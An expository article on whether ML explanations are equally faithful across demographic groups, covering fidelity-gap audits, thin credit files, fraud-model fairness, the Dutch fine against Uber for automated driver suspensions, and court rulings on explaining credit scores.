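A bank that does know its customers' gender can also check whether its explanations are as accurate for women as for men. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) illustrates why this matters with an example of a diagnostic model that wrongly relies on irrelevant details such as the name of the hospital. The explanations for male patients show this, so doctors use their own judgement. The explanations for female patients wrongly point to fever and heart rate, so doctors trust the model and misdiagnose more women.

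### How an average hides a gap

The fidelity gap is the difference in fidelity between explanations given for different groups. Suppose a bank explains its decisions to 10,000 customers. The explanations match the model for 97% of the 9,000 customers in one group and for 77% of the 1,000 in another. Average fidelity is high, at 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%, but the smaller group gets 230 of the 500 wrong explanations with only a tenth of the customers.

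Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measure the gap in two ways. If $F$ is the average fidelity for everybody, $F_j$ is the fidelity for group $j$ and $G$ is the number of groups, the measures are

$$\Delta=\max_j\,(F-F_j),\qquad \Delta^{\text{group}}=\frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{k<j}|F_k-F_j|$$

The first measure is how far accuracy for the worst-served group falls below the average, here 18 percentage points. The second measure is the average difference between pairs of groups, here 20 points. The first depends heavily on the size of the groups. If the larger group had the less accurate explanations, the average would be 79% and the first measure would be only 2 points, but the second would still be 20.

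### The audit of four datasets

Balagopalan's team trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four public datasets, then explained both models with LIME, SHAP and two other methods. The team counted a LIME explanation as correct if its simple linear model gave the same yes-or-no answer as the original. These were the gaps for LIME, in percentage points:

| Prediction | Groups | Logistic regression, between groups | Neural network, between groups | Neural network, worst group below average |
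|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 2.4 | 20.6 | 6.9 |
| Law student passes the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 1.5 | 12.2 | 21.4 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Defendant reoffends | Race (two groups) | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

The gaps between groups were larger for the neural networks, probably because a linear explanation can approximate a logistic regression more easily. The paper's introduction reports a gap of up to 7%, which seems to be based on AUC. The gap reached 20.6 points when measured by simple agreement.

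The income figures also imply that men had the worse explanations. With two groups, the worse-served group's shortfall from the average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the better-served group's share of the data. Here 6.9 is about a third of 20.6, so the worse-served group must make up about two thirds of the data, as men do. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, found women's incomes easier to predict in the same dataset, and a model that predicts a low income for nearly every woman would also be easy to imitate. Balagopalan and colleagues likewise warn that the worst-served group is not always the minority.

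The two other methods, a small decision tree and a generalized additive model (which adds up a separate curve for each variable), each imitate the original model for everybody at once. Their accuracy also differed between groups. Among law students, it was as much as 13.5 points below the average for the worst-served group.

The data in this audit are mostly single records. Each person has a fixed set of 6 to 49 variables, so the results can't show whether explanations of decisions based on sequences of payments or clicks have similar gaps.

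### Agreement is a weak test of fidelity

SHAP had no gap in any of the four datasets, but only because Shapley values add up to the model's score by definition. If an explanation of the invented bank account swapped the enrolment's 0.35 and the transfer's 0.45, the values would still add up to the score. When the team kept only the most important variables, as people usually do when presenting an explanation, SHAP also had gaps.

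Dai and colleagues used a test that does depend on the ranking. They added a little random noise to every variable except the five that an explanation ranked highest, and measured how much the prediction changed. If the explanation is good, the prediction should stay almost the same. They compared groups in three datasets, covering credit applicants, school students and criminal defendants, with two models for each. The gap between groups was significant in three of the six cases for SHAP and in only one for LIME, the reverse of what the agreement test would suggest.

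The full study also covered other qualities, such as whether an explanation stays the same when someone repeats the calculation. Of 162 combinations of data, model, method and measure, 30 had a significant difference between groups, compared with about eight expected by chance. Each test compared only five averages per group, so it could easily have missed smaller differences. The noise test may also make explanations seem worse for a group with more borderline scores, because noise moves a probability near 50% more than one near 0% or 100%.

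Explanations can also agree with the model equally often for two groups but err in opposite directions. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of men and 60% of women, and the explanations predict a different decision from the model's for 10% of each group, so fidelity is 90% for both. If every error for men predicts approval where the model refused, and every error for women predicts refusal where the model approved, anyone judging the model by its explanations would wrongly conclude that it approved 70% of men and 50% of women.

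Balagopalan and colleagues prove that this distortion always equals the difference between the groups' average errors. If $B$ is the model's answer, $E$ is the explanation's answer, and bars denote averages within groups $a$ and $b$, then

$$(\bar E_a-\bar E_b)-(\bar B_a-\bar B_b)=\overline{(E-B)}_a-\overline{(E-B)}_b$$

In the example, the average error is +0.10 for men and −0.10 for women, which produces the 20-point difference. An auditor should therefore report the direction of the errors as well as their number.

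### Attempts to narrow the gaps

Balagopalan's team first tried to improve the explanations. They fitted LIME's linear model, gave more weight to the examples it got wrong, and fitted it again. For the neural networks, this narrowed the gaps on three datasets but not on the defendants' data, and gaps of one or two points often remained. For the decision trees, they balanced the training data so that the groups were the same size. This usually made no significant difference, and it widened the gap for one of the hospital models.

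They also tried making the original model fairer. For law students, they reduced the difference between racial groups' predicted pass rates from 14 points to 9. The decision tree's fidelity gap fell from 7.4 points to 0.8 when measured by agreement, but rose from 5.8 to 7.0 when measured by AUC. Reducing the difference in pass rates to about 1 point produced a model that was easy to explain but useless, because it predicted a pass for more than 99% of students.

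Another experiment on the hospital data used only ten variables that revealed almost nothing about a patient's sex. The gaps in agreement fell to 0.6 points or less, while the AUC gaps for decision trees were still as high as 6.6 points. The new model predicted death for only about 3% of patients, so an explanation that predicted survival for everybody would agree with it about 97% of the time. The small gaps in agreement are therefore weak evidence that the explanations improved.

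It is also unclear how much these gaps affect decisions. The team simulated an admissions officer who uses a model and its explanations to choose law students. As the simulated fidelity gap grew, the officer's decisions became less accurate for one sex than for the other. The team estimated that this could mean more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applications a year. But their assumption about how explanations affect the officer came from a study of a different task. A person who wants to contest a decision needs an accurate explanation whether or not it changes what the officer decides.

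### What causes the gaps

Mhasawade and colleagues looked for causes by generating data for 20,000 people and changing one property at a time. They explained each model with LIME. These were the largest gaps between groups for a neural network:

| Problem in the data | Largest gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One group has few people in the training data | 1.6 |
| The training data leave out part of one group | 4.5 |
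| The same information predicts different outcomes in each group | 27.6 |
| The model lacks a variable that affects the outcome | 1.6 |

Having few members of a group in the training data had little effect by itself on the gap in explanation accuracy between groups. The gap was largest when the same information meant different things in different groups, and in that case, giving the model each person's group reduced it. Leaving out a protected attribute can therefore make explanations less equally accurate across groups. The size of each gap depends on how severe the researchers made each problem, so the ranking may differ in real data.

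Behavioural histories could easily have the most serious of these problems. *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (2026) notes that a week without activity in an online course may reflect a job, caring for relatives or poor access to a computer rather than a loss of interest. At a bank, enrolling a phone is routine for a customer who joined yesterday but may be a warning sign for one whose account has been quiet for ten years.

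### Thin histories

Newcomers to a country and young people often have short financial records. Economists use the term "thin file" for a credit record with few accounts or few years of history. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used the credit reports of 50 million Americans to measure how thin files affect credit scores. They compared minority with non-minority applicants and low-income with higher-income ones, but did not study newcomers or young people separately.

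Blattner and Nelson's data also covered refused applicants. Most people who are refused a mortgage have other debts, such as credit cards or car loans, so the researchers checked whether these applicants fell at least 90 days behind on those.

The scores predicted default less accurately for disadvantaged groups. AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants and 9% lower for those on low incomes. It was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Differences in file length, past defaults and loan types explained roughly half of the gap between groups. Training a separate model for each group, or giving the groups equal weight, made almost no difference. Files with so few accounts probably contain too little information for any model to do much better.

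Blattner and Nelson did not study explanations, and a less reliable score can still be explained just as faithfully. Suppose a lender refuses a newcomer with only three recorded events because one is a late phone bill. Three events have only eight possible combinations, so the lender can calculate exact Shapley values. The explanation can be perfectly faithful even if one late bill is a poor predictor of whether the newcomer would repay.

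The following claims about explanations are inferences. Random sampling should cause more error for long histories, which have too many combinations of events to score them all, so established customers may get less reliable explanations in this respect. Other errors probably affect short histories more. A baseline input averaged over established customers may look nothing like a newcomer's record. A model trained mainly on long histories may also give unpredictable outputs when an explanation method masks one event in a history of only three.

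If short histories do get worse explanations, a gap between age groups can appear even when the method never uses age. Take these invented figures:

| | Under 25 | 25 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Share with short histories | 70% | 10% |
| Fidelity for short histories | 80% | 80% |
| Fidelity for long histories | 96% | 96% |
| **Fidelity overall** | **84.8%** | **94.4%** |

The gap is 9.6 points, but it disappears when the bank compares customers whose histories are equally long. From this comparison, the bank would learn that it should improve its explanations of short histories. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found a similar mechanism in explanations written by language models. Certain values in the data triggered the models' mistakes regardless of a person's group, but those values were more common in some groups.

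### Tests on sequences

No one seems to have published measurements of the fidelity gap on years of payments or clicks. In the closest work, *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested six attribution methods on five language models, mostly with pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". In 72.4% of 5,040 runs, the quality of the explanations differed significantly between male and female sentences. Differences were still common after the team trained models from scratch on perfectly balanced pairs.

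These figures probably overstate the problem for credit or fraud models. In many of the runs, the model had to identify the gender in a sentence, so comparing male with female sentences also meant comparing two different predictions. Baer and colleagues showed in time series experiments that masking tests can favour one predicted class over another even when the data involve no groups of people. When Dhaini and colleagues used short descriptions of criminal defendants to predict reoffending, they found a significant difference in fidelity in 63% of runs when they deleted words completely, but in fewer than 40% when they faded them out.

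Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, used time-ordered records from the first 24 hours of 43,005 intensive care stays to predict deaths in hospital. Their models relied on race more for some groups of patients than for others. Accurate explanations of a model that treats groups differently should also differ between those groups, so this result doesn't show that the explanations were less accurate for some groups. The team compared explanation methods by removing features and retraining the models, but only for all patients together. Repeating that comparison for each group would be a natural next step.

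### Equal explanations and unequal false alarms

Testing whether explanations are equally accurate for different groups requires a separate audit from testing whether the model treats those groups equally. An audit of the model compares its decisions with actual outcomes, such as fraud or repayment. Outcome data isn't needed to audit the explanations, because they are compared with the model itself, but the auditor must be able to run the model. Both audits require knowing which group each person belongs to.

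*Predicting first-episode homelessness among US Veterans using longitudinal EHR data* (2026) compares how well models that use long histories predict homelessness in different groups. For predictions three months ahead, one model scored 4.3 percentage points lower for the worst-served age group than for the best-served one. The score also falls when cases are rarer, so the gap may partly reflect a lower rate of homelessness in the worst-served group.

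In an earlier fraud audit, *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models*, Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues (2024) trained models on two public sets of artificial card payments, with and without the cardholder's gender as an input. They set the threshold so that the model raised five false alarms for every fraud it caught. At that threshold, the model caught similar shares of fraud for men and women, but the false positive rates differed when the team measured the gap as a share of the higher rate.

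This division matters because false alarms are rare. Suppose a model wrongly flags 0.2% of men's honest payments and 0.3% of women's. The difference is only 0.1 percentage points, but it is a third of the women's rate. If false alarms were independent, 18% of men and 26% of women would have at least one payment wrongly flagged over 100 honest payments.

Removing gender from the inputs did not reduce the gaps. Kamalaruban and colleagues suspect that other details stood in for it, which fits with Sber's success in inferring gender from transactions. *KAISEN* (2026), on auditing medical risk models, likewise warns that health records contain indirect clues to patients' circumstances, such as their neighbourhood and access to care.

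The evidence on fraud is limited, however. The payments are artificial, so any difference between men and women comes from the software that generated them. Each test set covers only about 1,000 cardholders, and a few unusual ones could have caused much of the gap. The ten repeated runs varied the model's training but not the cardholders, so they do not rule this out.

Error rates can differ between men and women even when gender has an attribution of zero. Suppose a fraud model does not use gender but flags 10% of innocent customers whose accounts are less than a year old, and 1% of other innocent customers. Half of the innocent women and a fifth of the innocent men have new accounts. The false positive rate is then 5.5% for women and 2.8% for men. An explanation that attributes zero to gender is exactly right for every customer, so the fidelity gap is zero even though innocent women are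 almost twice as likely to be flagged.

Whether the fraud model is fair depends on the standard. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a paper on credit decisions, cites an older idea from psychology that a fair procedure applies the same rules to everyone. The model meets this standard but fails a test of equal false positive rates. If the bank used gender to equalize the rates, the attribution to gender would no longer be zero.

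### What auditors need access to

A model's owner can make explanations look fairer than the model is, so auditors need access to the model itself. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue more generally that records of past decisions and explanations cannot show whether the explanations are fair without assumptions about cause and effect. An auditor who can submit altered histories and see the new scores can test some of those assumptions directly.

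Auditors need to consider more than their level of access when choosing a test. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) studies auditors who see only part of a model's output and checks their conclusions against results for the full test data. With a tolerance of five percentage points, whether a model passed depended on the dataset and the measure of fairness.

An audit can also fail without anyone noticing. *KAISEN* therefore first tests the audit on artificial data with a known disparity, breaking the audit's assumptions one at a time to see whether the results reveal the failure. For behavioural histories, an auditor could deliberately make the explanations worse for customers with short records and check whether the audit finds the gap.

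## Uber drivers suspended for suspected fraud and low ratings

Drivers who lose their accounts on a platform know too little about its software to audit it. In 2020, a group of French Uber drivers complained to a regulator, which led the Dutch data protection authority to fine Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. The authority found that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had suspended drivers without human involvement and had permanently closed some accounts.

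### The fine and Uber's defence

The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch data protection authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's October 2026 summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the software suspended accounts temporarily over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed them permanently if ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations but appealed the fine, and no court has made a final ruling.

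Uber disputes much of this. Sterling, a Reuters journalist who saw the decision, reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without human review. Uber also denies ever automating a permanent closure, which contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings. In a statement carried by ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company called the policies "historic" and said it had dropped them years ago.

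Uber considers the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and drivers suspended for suspected fraud, so the total could be much higher. The authority has not published its own count, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover. The fine is about 1.85% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025, below the legal maximum of 4%.

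### Which behaviour led to a suspension

According to Sterling, Uber's systems treated behaviour such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them as possible fraud. Software can measure a detour by comparing the route with a shorter one, but it has to infer a driver's intention from a pattern such as repeated cancellations. Ratings don't require this inference, but they are passengers' opinions, and a passenger may blame the driver for a traffic jam.

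The public summaries from the two regulators do not describe the type of software, its thresholds or how many past trips it considered. Uber may have used a trained model, fixed rules such as a minimum average rating, or both. If the software used fixed rules, drivers did not need feature attribution, because Uber could have told them the rules.

The summaries also leave out how often the software flagged honest drivers. Even a fairly accurate system can make many such mistakes when fraud is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 drivers cheat, and the software catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900. It then suspends 99 honest drivers and 90 cheats, so more than half of the suspended drivers are honest.

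### When a decision counts as automated

The fine is based mainly on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

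Article 22 applies when a driver's score leads to a significant decision and nobody has properly considered the case. It does not stop a platform from scoring its drivers. It covers any type of software, from a fixed rule to a neural network.

Uber argued that its fraud suspensions were usually brief, which could matter because the effect has to be significant. A ten-minute block on a quiet morning might not qualify, but losing a weekend's work probably would. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's account of the case, describes the effect as significant because blocked drivers can't work or earn money through the app. It doesn't mention a minimum length of suspension.

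A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having someone approve every suspension without reviewing it, so European guidelines require human involvement to be more than symbolic. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a Leiden University site, quote another part of the guidelines, under which a decision is not solely automated if the person making it also considers other factors. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority's 2025 draft guidance goes a little further, saying that reviewers should overrule the software when the case calls for it.

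In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. PPC Land suggests that the Uber case would have looked different under that text.

### What drivers could learn in court

Dutch judges had already examined Uber's human reviews. WageIndicator's *March 2021* summarises a case about four drivers, in which Uber's risk team used software to detect possible fraud and closed an account only if two employees agreed. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that, in another case that year, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers because it regarded their dismissals as solely automated. The court gave that judgment by default, without hearing Uber's side, so it is weak evidence of how the reviews worked.

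In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on London drivers' requests for information and concluded that Uber's reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. Uber had closed the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without any personal contact, as WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes. Requiring two employees to agree offers little protection if both look at the same software warning and neither hears from the driver.

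The ruling weakens Uber's defence that it never permanently closed an account for fraud without human review. But the ruling concerned only a few drivers, and the regulator's later finding on fraud covered temporary suspensions.

Two other rulings on the same day dealt with how Uber matched drivers to passengers and set fares, and with the scores kept by Ola, another ride-hailing company. Ola assigned its drivers a fraud probability score and an earnings profile. Eurofound's *District Court of Amsterdam Ola does not need to provide further information* describes how a lower court had already ordered Ola to give drivers access to the information behind both.

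The appeal court granted most of the drivers' requests but rejected one driver's. According to Metikoš, the court required the companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons.

These two requirements can conflict. Suppose cancellations account for 60% of a fraud score on average, detours for 30% and complaints for 10%. A driver who never cancels may have a high score entirely because of detours, but the average weights would make cancellations look like the main reason. If, as Metikoš argues, the court required a genuine explanation of the decision, average weights would not be enough for this driver.

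Uber and Ola objected that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that withholding everything was neither proportionate nor necessary, since disclosing only some of the information could protect those secrets. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the ruling on closed accounts.

The appeal court also held that the right to this information applies only to solely automated decisions. A platform that adds a genuine human reviewer may therefore have to explain less to its drivers, even if the reviewer relies heavily on the score. Metikoš criticises this result and prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 granted a similar request about a partly automated decision.

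Article 22 could apply to much more than suspensions. In Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a foundation representing drivers in seven countries claims that Uber also breaks the rule when its software sets pay and allocates trips. Economists hired by the foundation made a preliminary estimate that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. A single trip offer hardly affects anyone's income, so the claim probably depends on the combined effect of thousands of small decisions, and explaining any one of them would reveal very little.

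### Three explanations of one suspension

The following example is an illustration, and Uber's software may work quite differently. Suppose a platform scores drivers on their trips over the past week. On Monday, a driver takes a long route because a road is closed. On Wednesday, the driver takes another at the passenger's request. On Friday, the driver accepts a trip and cancels it when the passenger doesn't appear. The software counts all three trips as suspicious, and the platform suspends anyone who scores above 0.45:

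| Suspicious trips | Score | Suspended? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | No |
| 1 | 0.20 | No |
| 2 | 0.40 | No |
| 3 | 0.70 | Yes |

The platform could explain the suspension in at least three ways:

| Kind of explanation | What the driver would read |
|---|---|
| Event-level attribution | Monday's, Wednesday's and Friday's trips each added 0.20 to a starting score of 0.10. |
| Counterfactual explanation | Your account would have stayed open if you had followed the suggested route on Monday. |
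| Plain rule | We suspend anyone with three suspicious trips in a week. A trip is suspicious if the route is at least 20% longer than the one we suggest, or if you accept the trip and then cancel. |

The attributions are Shapley values. A suspicious trip adds 0.10, 0.20 or 0.30 to the score depending on whether it enters the calculation first, second or third, which averages 0.20. The driver learns from the attributions which trips to check. Two suspicious trips score only 0.40, so the account would have stayed open without Monday's trip. But the driver could easily conclude that disputing that trip alone is pointless, because subtracting its 0.20 from 0.70 leaves 0.50, which is still above the limit.

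The counterfactual explanation is useless as advice, because the driver could not have used a closed road. But it is very useful for an appeal, because proof of the road closure would be enough to overturn the suspension. The platform should also mention that justifying either of the other two trips would be enough, since the driver may have better evidence for one of those.

The plain rule has perfect fidelity here because the score passes 0.45 only with the third suspicious trip. Unlike the other two explanations, it also includes the definition of a suspicious trip, so the driver can object that the definition makes no exception for closed roads or passengers' requests. Cheats could also use the rule, by stopping after two suspicious trips a week, so a platform may want to keep it secret. If the software were a neural network, such a short rule would probably only approximate its decisions,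 and the platform would have to check how often the rule matched them.

A complete explanation of how a driver's average rating was calculated can still leave out why passengers gave low ratings. Suppose a platform closes accounts whose average over the last 100 ratings falls below 4.60. A driver with 89 five-star ratings and 11 one-star ratings averages 4.56, and would have kept the account with an average of 4.60 if one of those 11 passengers had given five stars instead. The driver can check this arithmetic but can't tell from it whether a passenger gave one star because of dangerous driving or because of the driver's accent.

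### Whether a reviewer can disagree with the score

Suppose an employee reviews the invented driver's suspension but sees only the score and the three attributions. The employee could overrule the software but would have no good reason to, because the attributions correctly describe how it reached 0.70. The software wrongly treated a closed road, a passenger's request and an absent passenger as signs of fraud, but the score contains no evidence of this.

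The employee might notice other errors from the attributions alone, such as a large attribution to a trip that went normally or, more seriously, to the driver's nationality. But to judge whether this driver cheated, the employee needs the map, the road closures, the messages with the passengers and the driver's own account. These are the "other factors" that the guidelines refer to. A review based only on the attributions would probably count as symbolic, however much authority the employee had.

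Better information doesn't guarantee better decisions either, as Amarasinghe and colleagues found when they gave fraud analysts genuine and fake explanations.

The share of suspensions that reviewers overturn is also a poor measure of whether their work is meaningful. Suppose the software suspends 1,000 drivers, 100 of whom are innocent, and reviewers overturn 100 suspensions:

| How reviewers decide | Innocent drivers reinstated | Cheats reinstated | Suspensions overturned |
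|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| By checking the evidence | 80 | 20 | 10% |

A regulator could distinguish the two by adding test cases with known answers, such as a detour around a documented road closure, and counting how many the reviewers get right.

Uber emphasises that drivers can appeal, but they may already have lost income by the time they do. PPC Land quotes Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, as saying that a person should have looked at these decisions first. A platform could let drivers keep working until somebody has reviewed the warning, though a driver who really was cheating would then have more time to overcharge passengers.

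### New rights under the Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses several of these problems. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a platform worker's account. It doesn't repeat the exceptions for contracts and consent in Article 22 of the GDPR, so a platform can't use those to justify an automatic suspension. The directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put its rules into national law.

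The directive also covers decisions that software merely supports, which closes the gap that Metikoš criticised. The invented driver would have a right to:

- general information about the main factors the software considers and their relative importance
- written reasons for the suspension, no later than the day it takes effect
- a contact person with whom to discuss the facts and the reasons
- a review on request, with a written reply within two weeks

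Two weeks is a long time for a driver with no other income. The directive also doesn't specify what kind of explanation a platform must give. Average weights might be enough for the general information, but the written reasons have to be about the particular driver. A list of attributions might not be enough, because it leaves out why the platform considered each trip suspicious. In the example, the plain rule and a list of the three trips would give the driver most of what they need for an appeal.

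A directive takes effect through national law, and workers generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. Drivers in a country that missed the deadline would therefore have to rely mainly on the GDPR and existing national law. The directive doesn't apply in the United Kingdom, so it gives no new rights to London drivers like those who brought the Amsterdam cases.

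## Credit scores and the right to be told how they were reached

Uber both scored its drivers and suspended them, but in consumer lending a credit bureau usually calculates the score and a lender makes the decision. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), a commentary on German credit scoring, describes how this led banks to refer rejected customers to the credit bureau SCHUFA, which replied that it had only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

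In the EU, the main route to an explanation is Article 15 of the GDPR, which lets people see the data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions that Article 22 restricts, people can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Since 2023, European and German judges have clarified who must provide this information and what it must contain.

### When a score counts as a decision

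In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Hubrig explains that this applies when the score largely determines whether the person gets the contract. A credit bureau whose scores have this effect can no longer avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by arguing that the lender makes the decision.

Some lenders clearly rely on the score this heavily. gesetzefinden.at (2026) publishes an Austrian ruling about a mail-order company that could automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments when a customer's score was too low. A bank that considers the score alongside payslips and a conversation is harder to classify. The ruling also left applicants with a case that is hard to prove, because they can't see how the bank used the score.

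### What a bureau has to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case in which a mobile operator refused a woman known as CK a phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The bureau later told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but the score it sent her showed very good credit standing and so could not explain the refusal.

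A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what information CK should receive. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the bureau to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the bureau's answer.

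The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that the Vienna judges could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result.

The words "actually applied" amount to a requirement that the explanation match how the score was reached. Equal weighting didn't fit the refusal, however plausible it may have sounded. The Court held that the bureau must explain any difference between the score it sent CK and the one behind the refusal, but set no test for whether an explanation matches the model. It treated CK's right to check her own data as a separate part of Article 15 and did not adopt the expert's list of comparison scores.

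Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court rejected this blanket rule. A bureau that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. An authority with enough access could rerun the model on altered histories to test the explanation, although the ruling doesn't require it to.

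### Weights and trade secrets at SCHUFA

Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases about SCHUFA's scores on 21 October 2026. SCHUFA won all four appeals, but Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that the written reasons still require it to explain a score that decided whether a bank or shop would deal with somebody. SCHUFA has to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other, and it can't refuse merely by calling the method a trade secret.

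The types of data included past defaults, recent credit applications, the amount of credit in use, the length of the credit history, and general data such as date of birth and gender. SCHUFA had already sent each claimant a table with a risk rating for every type, so they mainly lacked an explanation of how it had reached and combined the ratings.

The German judges also made it easier to prove that a score caused a refusal. According to Hubrig, courts will presume that it did if the refusal follows soon after SCHUFA sends the score. But Hubrig criticises the judges for granting the fuller explanation only to people who have already suffered a concrete disadvantage. Somebody who wants to check the method before applying for a mortgage has no right to that explanation.

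The cases now return to the Higher Regional Court of Dresden, which has to examine each score separately. Rijo notes that the federal judges questioned whether the right covers SCHUFA's "base score" at all, since SCHUFA calculates it only for consumers themselves. The Dresden court will probably also have to decide how precise an explanation of the weights must be.

SCHUFA has been replacing the disputed method. Blasek (2025) counted more than 250 criteria behind SCHUFA's six industry scores, whereas the new score uses twelve. A new German rule on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026. An earlier draft, which lapsed, would have required credit bureaus to disclose the weights of the most influential criteria.

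### One refusal explained three ways

Suppose a bureau's model estimates the risk that an applicant will default, and a lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 10%. The applicant paid bills late in March and September and has borrowed much more since October. These are the model's estimates for different versions of the history:

| Late payments | Borrowing steady | Borrowing has risen |
|---|---|---|
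| None | 2% | 4% |
| One | 3% | 7% |
| Two | 6% | 15% |

The applicant's risk is 15%, so the lender refuses the loan. Each method would produce a different explanation:

| Method | What the applicant would read |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Your estimated risk is 15%. Each late payment added 4 percentage points and the rise in your borrowing added 5, to a starting risk of 2%. |
| Counterfactual explanation | We would have approved the loan if you had paid either bill on time, or if your borrowing had not risen. |
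| Probe | The model's embedding of your history resembles those of people who have recently lost income. |

Feature attribution comes closest to what the German judges asked for, but a model like this has no fixed weights to disclose. Two late payments add 4 points to the risk if borrowing is steady and 11 points if it has risen. The attribution averages over such cases, so the 8 points for late payments and 5 for borrowing apply only to this applicant. These figures also depend on how the bureau groups the data, and become 7.5 and 5.5 if it treats both late payments as a single input.

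The counterfactual explanation fits the suggestion in the Austrian case. But the bureau may not know the lender's 10% limit, in which case it could say only that one fewer late payment would have reduced the risk to 7%. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that a slight alteration may invalidate a counterfactual, and that changing one thing can affect others. For example, the applicant might have had to borrow more to pay September's bill on time.

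The probe's result would satisfy neither court, because the score may not depend on the property the probe detected. A guess that an applicant has lost income may itself be personal data, which the applicant could ask to see and dispute. Probes are more useful to a regulator, who could use them to check whether a score reveals gender, as the embeddings in banks' customer models do.

None of these texts describes the procedure, so the bureau would still have to explain in plain language which years of payments the model covers, that it compares the applicant with earlier borrowers, and that the lender sets the limit.

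### Whether an explanation can show that the refusal was wrong

The applicant could receive the same explanations whether the refusal was right or wrong. If 8% of people with this history actually default, the lender should have approved the loan under its own rule, and if 20% default, it was right to refuse. The model's estimate is 15% in both cases, so the attributions are the same.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, develop this argument formally. In terms of the example, let $x$ be the applicant's true data, $p(x)$ the real risk for people with those data, and $\tau$ the lender's limit. The lender should refuse when

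$$p(x)>\tau$$

but it actually refuses when

$$\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's estimate and $\tilde x$ is the recorded data. An explanation describes how $\hat p$ responds to changes in the data. To show an error, the applicant also has to know something about the real risk or the true data.

People have some expectations about the real risk, for instance that nearly identical applicants should get the same decision. Suppose a counterfactual explanation shows that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed €10 less. If the expectation is right, one of these two decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval. Similarly, if LIME indicates that late payments lower the estimated risk, the model's estimates are probably wrong for this applicant or similar ones, but the error may be too small to change any decision.

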